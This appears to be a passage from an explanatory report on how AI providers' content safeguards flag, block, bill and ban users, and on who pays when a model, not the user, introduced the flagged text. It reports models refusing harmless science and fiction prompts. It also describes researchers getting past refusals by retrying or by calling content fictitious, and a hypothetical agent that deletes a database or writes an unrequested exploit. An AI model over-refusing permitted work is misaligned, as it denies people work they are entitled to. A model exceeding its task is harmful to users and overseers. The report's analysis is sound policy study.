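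To comply with OpenAI's policy, Latitude's staff also had to read players' stories. This upset people who used the game for private fiction, including sexual stories about adults, which the rules still allowed. One player had found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game and used it to download several hundred thousand. In a sample of 188,000, 31% contained words that suggested explicit sexual content, so reviewers looking for banned material could have come across a lot of permitted fiction. Latitude stopped the manual reading in August 2021.

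Meanwhile, players had discovered that some of the banned content came from the model's training. Latitude had fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) on its own data without screening that data properly, and players found unsafe material in it. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data. The game therefore kept adding forbidden content to people's stories. Latitude admits that it banned some players "for content they didn't write", but doesn't say how many.

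An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* offers one possible explanation for those bans. The commenter claims the system automatically banned players who sent the AI's own text back to it to continue the story. Nobody has verified this, but it is plausible, because a filter on incoming text would check the model's words as if the player had typed them.

In August 2021, Latitude and OpenAI agreed that if a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the request would go to one of Latitude's own models. These models were slower, but Latitude expected fewer incorrect flags and more freedom for players. Under this early form of fallback, OpenAI's filter could still flag a story by mistake, but that would slow the game down instead of cutting off the player's access to it.

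### OpenAI's steps for ChatGPT users

OpenAI scans ChatGPT prompts, replies and uploads. When it finds a problem, it typically warns the user or blocks the reply. It reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances.

A warning can still affect later penalties. In a 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of policy violations and warns users that their account may be terminated. After repeated misuse, OpenAI may disable one service or close the whole account. If the novelist's poison scene entered that history as a violation, it could make her next flag more serious, even if that flag had nothing to do with chemistry.

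When OpenAI's reviewers decide that someone has committed a bannable offence, the company aims to revoke access immediately rather than in steps. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI describes this process mainly for users who may be planning violence, and trained staff first assess the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour. This review gives an innocent user a better chance than AI Dungeon's automatic bans did, provided that the reviewer checks whether the user or the assistant introduced the violence.

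### Safety identifiers

A developer's account can carry traffic from thousands of people, so OpenAI needs a different process for its API. It introduced the following steps with GPT-5.

1. A classifier assigns requests to levels of risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

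Without further information, OpenAI can't tell whether the risky requests come from one end user or many. If the novelist's writing app had 10,000 users and three of them kept asking for weapons information, the third step would cut off all 10,000.

A safety identifier, a code that the developer sends with each request and keeps the same for each end user, lets OpenAI act against individual users instead of the developer. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* recommends hashing a username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise the same person again without learning who they are. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID. Identifiers are optional and don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a developer has to send them to each one separately.

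When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks that user's identifier. Every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so discovering that a block was a mistake wouldn't restore the identifier.

The app's developer could technically give the novelist a new code. But OpenAI tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. A developer who believed her would risk everyone else's service by helping her. The developer may also know too little to judge, since OpenAI's safety case record contains an identifier, a notice marked "warning" or "deactivation", and a reason that can be blank.

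Safety identifiers are still fairer than cutting off 10,000 people for what three of them did, but they also put the consequences of a mistake on one person. Without the identifiers, the novelist's flagged scene would be a tiny part of the app's traffic and would probably not affect anyone's access.

### Temporary limits for cybersecurity

OpenAI treats suspected cybersecurity misuse more leniently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company is still calibrating these safeguards and may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. The identifier blocks described above currently apply to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

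| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Action against one end user | Complete block on the identifier | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings |
| Action against an organisation | Warning, then loss of access if the requests continue | Temporary loss of access, which can affect everyone if the developer doesn't send identifiers |
| How access returns | No current way to unblock an identifier | After a seven-day period, or earlier if support agrees |

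A lasting block is appealing in biology because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. But OpenAI's reason for caution in cybersecurity applies to biology too, since its GPT-5 biology monitor also produced many wrong flags in testing. A rule that requires high confidence should make fewer mistakes, though OpenAI gives no error rate for the blocks themselves. OpenAI could refuse dangerous requests just as firmly and still be able to reverse a block on a person.

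### Anthropic's more sensitive filters

Anthropic warns people when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and it may ban accounts for repeated violations. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds for the customer's entire account. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing.

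For users who repeatedly violate its policies, Anthropic may also turn on enhanced safety filters, which make its detection models more sensitive. It removes them after a period with few or no violations. This is a sensible way to watch, rather than ban, someone who keeps asking for dangerous material, but mistaken flags can trigger the filters, which can then produce more mistaken flags.

Suppose the normal threshold for a flag is a score of 0.8, and the novelist's laboratory scenes usually score 0.7, so most of them pass. Then two unusually vivid scenes score 0.85, and Anthropic wrongly counts both as violations. If it then lowers her threshold to 0.6, her ordinary scenes will be flagged too. Each new flag makes her look more like a repeat violator, even though her writing hasn't changed.

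The lower threshold also makes it harder for her to complete the period of few or no violations that would end the enhanced filtering. As an invented example, suppose the period covers 200 exchanges. If the normal filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them, her chance of at least one wrong flag is about 10%. If the more sensitive filter wrongly flags 0.5%, her chance rises to 63%. One wrong flag might not prolong the enhanced filtering, since Anthropic tolerates a few violations, and human review could remove wrong flags from her history. Anthropic doesn't state how long the period lasts, how many violations it allows or whether a person checks them.

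Old conversations could add to the problem. When the novelist returns to an earlier chapter, the app resends the text and the filters check it again. They could now block a scene that passed under the normal threshold, even though neither she nor the model has written anything new.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT so that, when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, it is more cautious about sharing information that could be misused. This might make a thriller written with ChatGPT duller, but it should also leave less text for a safeguard to flag. A more sensitive filter, by contrast, flags more of what the model already writes.

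### How many flags a frequent user can expect

Because penalties often depend on repetition, even a very low flag rate can matter to someone who uses a service heavily. If each exchange has the same probability r of being flagged, and flags are independent of one another, then over n exchanges:

expected flags = n × r

probability of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Anthropic's two-stage classifier flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so r is 0.0005. Over 6,000 exchanges, the expected number of flags is 6,000 × 0.0005 = 3. The probability of no flags is 0.9995^6000, or about 5%, so the probability of at least one is about 95%.

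| Exchanges | Expected flags | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Someone who sends 16 messages a day reaches 6,000 in just over a year. If a coding agent makes 40 requests for each instruction and its user gives ten instructions a day, it reaches 6,000 in 15 days, assuming the safeguard counts every request as an exchange. A rule that penalised people after three flags, however long they took to collect, would therefore be most likely to penalise the heaviest users.

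#### Why real flags cluster

The risk of a flag varies between exchanges, although the calculation assumes it is constant. Someone who writes about laboratories will have a higher rate than someone who asks for recipes. One flag can also lead to more, because a flagged passage can trigger the safeguard again each time the software resends it.

If 1,000 users have 6,000 exchanges each and 0.05% of exchanges are flagged, those users receive 3,000 flags in total. If the flags were independent, about 950 users would have at least one. But if, at the same overall rate, all the flags fell on 100 users who work on sensitive subjects, those users would average 30 each and the other 900 would have none.

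Because flags cluster, the 95% figure probably overstates how many people get flagged and understates how many flags each of them gets. Clustering also makes the number of flags a poor guide to the number of incidents. If the novelist's app sent the supervisor's speech again with each of ten later messages, and a safeguard flagged it every time, her account could have 11 flags from a single passage. A provider that treated these as 11 violations would be punishing her for how the software works.

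#### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that a safeguard flags, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Calculating the false positive rate requires someone to check which flags were correct.

Suppose a safeguard flags 500 of a million exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05%, and reviewers find that 300 of the flagged texts break the policy. The other 200 flags are wrong, and since nearly all the exchanges are harmless, the false positive rate is about 0.02%. A user with 6,000 harmless exchanges would then expect 1.2 wrong flags, instead of the three calculated from the flag rate. If flags were independent, the user would have a 70% chance of at least one wrong flag.

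The false positive rate doesn't count every innocent user who is flagged. Suppose 300 of 500 flags correctly identify dangerous text, but the model introduced that text unprompted in 30 of the 300 cases. Those 30 users were not at fault, so with the 200 false positives, 230 of the 500 flags would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to do this calculation for its own classifier.

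The 0.05% also covers only one safeguard, so checks for other subjects could add more flags. But providers may dismiss flags or ignore isolated ones, so three expected flags may lead to fewer than three penalties.

### Warnings and reports about child sexual abuse

Flags for some kinds of content can lead to a report outside the company. OpenAI's usage policies, as ConductAtlas quotes them, commit the company to reporting apparent abuse material, and cases where a child seems to be in danger, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This American nonprofit runs the CyberTipline, which receives such reports.

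On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced new ChatGPT warnings that interrupt attempts to find abusive material, explain the consequences and direct people to help. At the same time, OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, though they can still reach specialist support. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

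A 24-hour pause is much less damaging than an immediate ban, and a warning may stop someone before they do anything worse. Removing the conversation also makes sense, since the user shouldn't keep abusive material. But some AI Dungeon players got such material unprompted, and removal could leave a user in that position without a copy of the exchange to show that the model introduced it.

OpenAI released a new image classifier the same day. Based on its own evaluation on user-uploaded images, the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 100 images and 30 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 30 abusive ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 30% to about 58%, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about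 twice as likely to contain abuse.

Companies that tested the classifier still needed people to check its results. At fal, which runs AI image models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The remaining cases weren't necessarily mistakes, since a company may have good reasons not to ban someone, but these figures are a reason not to treat a flag as proof.

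Responsibility is also easier to settle for uploaded images than for generated ones. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers to associate every upload with a user. That user may not have made the image, but they did choose to send it. A record linking a generated image to a user can't show whether the user wanted what the model generated.

Text about preventing abuse could also get a user flagged. In a forum post titled *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer described losing an OpenAI account after building a bot to moderate chats on Discord, a messaging service. The developer had instructed the bot to delete sexual content involving children, and suspected that a filter had flagged those instructions. OpenAI's email mentioned an earlier warning, which the developer couldn't find. This is one person's unverified report.

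### Referrals to police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Cases with signs of serious danger first get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. The criteria are flexible because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, method and time.

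OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no earlier total for comparison. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the referrals were justified. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those details.

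One referral led to the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil in June 2026. Over nearly two months, he had written to ChatGPT about wanting to kill people, and police believe he planned to murder his eight-year-old son. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. A police official said officers had confirmed everything the company reported, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He was released 54 days after his arrest and had not been charged by then, but a court order still required him to wear an electronic tag and barred him from contact with the boy.

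His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the referral at least avoided presenting the model's words as his. But the replies could matter to the case, because they would show whether the chatbot discouraged him, went along with him or raised an idea first. A message such as "yes, do that" means little without the suggestion it answers. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to examine the whole conversation.

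The case also strongly supports referrals. The most alarming statements were apparently the man's own, and a child could have died if the provider had waited for certainty. A referral needs less certainty than a punishment because the police can investigate what a provider can't. But 54 days in custody is a serious consequence for someone prosecutors haven't charged, so the record sent to the police should include both sides of the conversation and label each one.

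Parents may hear about a penalty too. In July 2026, OpenAI updated *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), its Korean page on parental controls, to say it would alert parents when it bans their teenager's linked account for violent activity. It doesn't intend these alerts to cover fictional writing, gaming or abstract questions. That exclusion would help a teenage thriller writer only if the reviewers recognise the writing as fiction.

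### Whether the criteria separate the user's text from the model's

Much of the language in these policies is about what users write or try to do. Anthropic warns users about "their prompts". OpenAI's new warnings are for people who "attempt prompts" seeking child sexual abuse material, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). In an earlier warning email, published by Cyber Daily, OpenAI told a ChatGPT user that its systems had flagged "some of the requests" associated with their account.

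None of these statements rules out counting text the model added against the novelist, although on a generous reading she is safe because she never requested the poison procedure. OpenAI scans completions as well as prompts, and its consumer terms make users responsible for both. Its reviewers consider the whole interaction, so they can see whether the model introduced something, but they aren't clearly required to check. The word "requests" is also ambiguous, because a request to an API normally includes the model's earlier replies.

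OpenAI does make the distinction for another type of flag. Its misalignment monitoring checks whether an AI agent is following the user's instructions when it does something consequential, such as deleting data or sending sensitive files. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag from this system "does not establish that the user violated a policy". OpenAI tells developers to have the user or operator compare the agent's actions with the intended work.

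The same agent could fall under both systems. Suppose a user asks it to fix a failing test. If the agent deletes a database instead, OpenAI's monitoring treats the deletion as a possible error by the agent. If it writes a working exploit, the cybersecurity checks could count the exploit towards a limit on the user's access, even though the user didn't ask for it.

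## Who pays when a flag is wrong

A wrong flag can cause problems even if it never leads to a penalty. The novelist loses the end of her scene, the developer of her writing app may have to pay for text that a safeguard stopped, and the provider may have to deal with her complaint.

### What users lose

When a flag is wrong, the user usually loses time first. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about moderation of creative work on six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. Users of five of the six said harmless requests had been blocked. One ChatGPT user complained that redoing a message ten times to find the offending words would leave few messages for actual work.

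Some users began to censor themselves. One user of ChatGPT's image tool described thinking of an idea, becoming afraid of a warning and "then just not trying anything", and eventually gave up on the tool. A provider wouldn't see this harm in its flag counts. If worried users stopped sending harmless requests that might trigger the filter, the flag rate would fall, as though the filter had become more accurate.

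Others recognised that the model could be at fault. One commenter pointed out that a harmless prompt to Microsoft's image tool still allows "random imagery that you aren't in control of". Users who asked a chatbot to explain a block often got nonsense, because the model has no information about why a separate filter fired. The novelist could be misled by an invented reason and rewrite the wrong part of her request.

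Reddit complaints can't show how common wrong flags are. The study also found that the services generally blocked clearly malicious requests, and some users were glad of it.

How a chatbot refuses seems to matter a great deal. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the chatbot's style of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' views of what models should do, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Earlier research cited by Gao and colleagues found that people disliked flat, unexplained denials most and were more satisfied when the chatbot completed a related task instead. Falling back to another model may therefore annoy the novelist less than a block, even if the second model writes a duller scene.

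### Losing an account

A user suspended by mistake loses access to the assistant, not just one reply. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored access for users it had incorrectly suspended, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the company's status log. The incident lasted less than three hours.

Other users report longer disruptions. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one person quoted an email from OpenAI apologising for having "incorrectly deactivated" an account. The account came back on the free plan instead of the paid one. In *Account Deactivated*, another user described losing more than 30 custom chatbots and 15 agents that had become part of a business.

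Appealing quickly may have hurt one user. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron claims that OpenAI restored accounts it had mistakenly banned in a mass suspension, unless their owners had already appealed and lost. Support staff replied that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case, so the ban may have been unrelated to that mistake. They also said they couldn't reverse a final decision, and passed the user's question about a refund to another team.

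These accounts are unverified, and some of the suspensions may have come from fraud checks rather than flagged text. But a user banned over a model's words would lose the same things. One person in Gao and colleagues' study waited five months to recover an account after a ban linked to image moderation.

The researchers also examined the policies of 14 AI services in late 2024. Only five clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked text. On many services, the novelist could have appealed a ban but not the blocking of her scene.

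A wrong flag can also reduce the novelist's privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic logs all human access to the conversations it keeps for safety monitoring and doesn't train new models on them. Those limits help, but a reviewer might still read her unpublished chapter because of a speech she never requested. If she was using her employer's account, a warning about poisons could also damage her reputation at work, especially if it didn't show who wrote the passage.

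### How Anthropic bills blocked requests

Developers who use Anthropic's API pay for each token the model reads or writes. If a safeguard blocks a request, the charge depends on when the block occurs and, in some cases, on the subject of the request.

When Anthropic blocks a request before any output, it doesn't charge the developer if the block concerns cybersecurity or a general area of the usage policy, or if Anthropic names no category. If the block concerns biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, the developer pays the normal price for the input and gets an empty reply.

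Anthropic says it charges for these blocks "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Someone trying to defeat a classifier may send thousands of variations of a request, and if blocks were free, they could do this at no charge. Anthropic chose the three categories because it measured few false positives in them as of September 2026, and it may change the list. The charge is recent; when Fable 5 came out in June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) told developers that all blocks before output were free.

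Users can be charged for many harmless requests even when a classifier has few false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope. That scope deliberately includes "dual-use" subjects such as virology and toxicology, which can help both medicine and weapons development. A vaccine researcher could therefore ask a legitimate question, get a block that Anthropic counts as correct, and be charged for the request.

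If the safeguard fires partway through a reply, the developer pays for the input and the text already streamed, whatever the subject, even though Anthropic advises discarding that text.

This second rule matters for the novelist because the developer always pays if her request passes and the model then adds a poison procedure. The free blocks mostly help people whose own requests looked suspicious. If an old passage in the history triggered a free category on a later turn, the developer would also pay nothing, but only for that turn.

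### The credit for retries

Switching to a fallback model can also add cost because of prompt caching. When an app resends a long conversation, Anthropic can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge much less for it. Storing text in a cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and less on some. Each model has its own cache, so a fallback model would normally have to store the whole conversation again.

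Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains how the company refunds this extra cost. The refusal includes a code, which the developer sends with the retry. Anthropic then bills the retry as if the conversation had been with the fallback model all along. The credit doesn't refund the charge for using the first model.

Anthropic applies the credit automatically if the developer uses its built-in fallback. Developers who write their own retry have five minutes to redeem the code, and the retry's instructions, messages and tool settings must match those of the blocked request exactly. If the novelist rewords her message before the retry, the developer loses the credit. Refusals from Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, and refusals in large batches of requests don't come with a credit.

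If the first model had already run a web search, the developer can redeem the code only by continuing the unfinished reply. Some output settings make that impossible. The developer can still retry without the credit, but then pays Anthropic for a second search.

### The cost of one interrupted scene

Suppose the novelist's app sends 40,000 input tokens to Fable 5.2, and a complete scene would be 5,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A safeguard stops the scene either before it starts or after 3,000 tokens.

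Opus 5 takes over if the flag concerns biology, and Opus 4.8 takes over if it concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists both models at $5 for input and $25 for output.

With nothing in the cache, the mid-stream block costs:

Fable input: 40,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.32

Fable output: 3,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.12

The developer has now paid 44 cents for an unfinished scene. If Opus continues from the partial text, it reads 43,000 tokens for 21.5 cents and writes the remaining 2,000 for 5 cents, bringing the total to 70.5 cents. If the app doesn't stream replies, Opus starts again without the partial text and writes all 5,000 tokens.

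| What happens | Nothing cached | All 40,000 input tokens cached, with retry credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fable finishes the scene | 52.0 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Cybersecurity block before output, then Opus 4.8 | 32.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| Biology block before output, then Opus 5 | 64.5 cents | 15.3 cents |
| Block after 3,000 tokens, and Opus continues | 70.5 cents | 21.3 cents |
| Block after 3,000 tokens, and Opus starts again | 76.5 cents | 27.3 cents |

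These totals are right only if both models divide the text into the same number of tokens, which may not be exactly true. In the last row, 12 cents pays for 3,000 tokens that neither the developer nor the novelist sees.

Caching makes the extra cost of a block much smaller. Without the credit, Opus would have to store the 40,000 tokens for 25 cents instead of reading them for 2 cents. Some blocked requests cost less than a normal reply, but only because a cheaper model writes the response.

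Blocks would add little to a typical app's bill. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, they would add about $120 to a $520,000 bill for a million exchanges, even if every flag followed the most expensive path in the table. But safeguards could block far more of a biology research company's requests. If they blocked half before any output, the company's bill would rise by about 12% with nothing cached, and half its answers would come from the less capable model.

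### Costs for developers and their other customers

Developers also spend time detecting blocks. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The developer has to track refusals separately and configure a fallback everywhere the app sends a request, including retry buttons and background tasks. If a support team doesn't know this, a customer who reports an empty reply may get no useful answer.

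One person's flag can affect an app's other customers through rate limits, which cap how much an organisation can use a model in a given period. Blocked requests count towards the cap even when they are not billed, and each fallback attempt also counts towards the second model's cap. If a coding agent keeps resending a flagged conversation, it uses capacity that the other customers need.

If a customer's harmless request is wrongly flagged, the fallback model could be unable to answer it because flags in other people's conversations have used up its capacity. More seriously, repeated flags can make an entire organisation lose access. Both problems affect customers who did nothing to cause them and probably can't see why they happened.

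### What providers pay

Providers pay to run the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with about 1% for the later two-stage system.

People still have to handle complaints and appeals. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours. Software may handle some appeals, which would save staff time but could also repeat the original mistake.

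Wrong flags can also damage the provider's reputation. Blocks on ordinary work in April 2026 drew press coverage, including SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, though it could have avoided some of these complaints by delaying the model. It said that waiting for better safeguards would have held up general access by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Most customers got the model sooner and Anthropic could sell it sooner, but biologists had far more queries wrongly flagged. The decision was defensible because biologists could still use Opus, but it put much of the burden on people who weren't trying to misuse anything.

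### Bans, appeals and mistakes

Anthropic publishes ban totals in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices. The table uses the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions, and the rates are calculated from their rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
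| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The mix of people appealing may also have changed.

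The bans may not be comparable. The two 2025 editions mention only violations of the usage policy, while the two 2026 editions also mention the terms of service and the rules on which countries can use Claude. A person banned for connecting from an unsupported country may never have had a conversation flagged.

Neither success rate gives the share of bans that were wrong. In the first half of 2026, 0.37% of bans were overturned. That would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned person had appealed and won. If the people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, 10.6% of bans, about 1.2 million, would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because spammers and fraudsters have little reason to appeal when they can open another account.

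Some innocent people don't appeal. A Midjourney user in Gao and colleagues' study knew that support was available but said that contacting it took time and effort each time. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal, and some appeals in one period may concern bans from the previous one.

None of these totals separates bans based on the user's words from bans based on the model's. Anthropic does break down its child safety reports by how they originated. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. A similar breakdown of bans would at least show how many began with a content classifier. Someone would have to read a sample of the conversations to find out how many began with something the model added.

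### The professions most affected

The clearest evidence concerns scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports how Fable 5 scored when the testing company Vals AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With blocked questions passed to Opus 4.8, the combined score was 93.18%, the second best. When Vals AI counted the blocks as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

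The difference means that for nearly 38% of the questions, a safeguard blocked Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 then gave the right answer. These were exam questions, so most of the blocks probably prevented no harm. But the problem barely showed in the average across Vals AI's whole index, which fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when blocks were counted as failures.

Anthropic has since made the biology safeguards more precise, and reported in August 2026 that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This should help students, patients and doctors with ordinary questions. Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers can apply for a verification programme that offers looser safeguards on some other Claude models, but applying involves paperwork and a wait.

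Security specialists have a similar problem. Anthropic warns that people using Fable models for cybersecurity "should expect high fallback rates", although the models can help with routine tasks. It also offers them a verification programme, but according to SC Media, some users complained in April that Claude failed to recognise their approved exemptions when they used the API. Others reported flags on teaching materials about security and on work in computational structural biology, which models the shapes of molecules.

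Programmers may get flagged while doing work unrelated to security. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 later produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic said Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

These filters also affect fiction and game design, which seem less exposed than biology. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests how well AI tools help people design interactive stories. Fable 5 refused four of the benchmark's harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, refused even to rate two finished results.

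The researchers got past some of these refusals by trying again, and others only by stating that the content was fictitious. The novelist could do the same, but she would first have to know that her request was the problem. If the model had added the poison procedure on its own, calling the scene fiction might make no difference.

Artists can have prompts wrongly rejected because of the subjects they work on. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) studied queer artists' experiences with image tools and compared prompts that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had accepted with those it had rejected. Rejected prompts were more likely to contain sexual words, criticism of the police, and words such as "knives" and "corpses", which an artist might also use for a thriller's cover. "Female" was among the 40 words most associated with rejection, while "male" was associated with acceptance. The researchers caution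 that this was not a full audit, and the words may have appeared in different kinds of prompts. If the filter reacted to "female" itself, an artist who drew women would have received more rejections than one who drew men in the same poses.

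## Tracing who caused the flagged text

Before counting a flag against the novelist, a provider would need to know whether she caused the model to write the poison procedure. Role labels can't show this because they record only who wrote the text.

In a simple case, a user asks an assistant to translate a harmful passage. The translation is labeled "assistant", although the user supplied the substance. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, attached 1,357 harmful passages to nine harmless tasks and gave them to nine language models. When the task was translation, just over half of the passages led to a harmful reply on average.

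Counting each side's messages doesn't show who caused the flagged text. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers leave open whether the claims prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length.

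Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. To establish a cause, someone has to change the suspected cause, rerun the conversation from the same point and compare the results. AI models that only read the transcript do badly at finding the cause. The best of them found the decisive step in about 14% of cases on one benchmark, according to Shah (2026) in *Causal Agent Replay*.

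### Replacing a message and replaying the conversation

In a counterfactual test, the tester replaces one user message with a neutral one, has the model write its later replies again, and measures how far the harm score falls:

Δ = harm score of the original conversation − harm score after the replacement

If a conversation scores 0.90 and replacing one message lowers the score to 0.30, Δ is 0.60.

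Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, used this test to build MTAG-Bench, a set of 4,167 conversations. The main part pairs 1,217 conversations in which the user pursues a harmful goal with 1,217 harmless ones. Another 1,146 serve only to train a detector of unsafe conversations. The remaining 587 are harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, reserved for a harder test. Language models wrote the users' messages, and two older open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, answered them.

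The researchers made the evidence labels in five steps.

1. An AI judge finds the first clearly unsafe reply.
2. Software selects user messages near that reply and earlier ones that may have contributed.
3. It replaces one message, or a passage within one, with neutral wording such as "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?"
4. The model answers again while the other user messages stay the same, and the judge scores the new replies.
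5. The size of Δ determines the label.

| Δ | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | Strong evidence |
| At least 0.25 but below 0.40 | Weak evidence, which counts 70% as much in training |
| Less than 0.15 in either direction | Little effect, so the text can serve as a negative example |

For these replays, the researchers set the models to give the same answer whenever the input was the same. They discarded any trial in which an unedited replay failed to reproduce the original conversation exactly, because random variation could otherwise look like an effect of the replacement.

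Of the 1,217 harmful conversations, 632 had at least one passage with strong evidence and six had only weak evidence. In the other 579, no single passage was supported. The cause may have been spread over several messages, or the model may have produced the harmful text with little prompting. Some of these conversations may not have been harmful. Two people checked those of the 1,217 that were in the test set, and both considered 84.2% of the strong-evidence group at least partly unsafe, compared with 41.9% of the group without a supported passage.

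### MTAG-Probe and the AI judges

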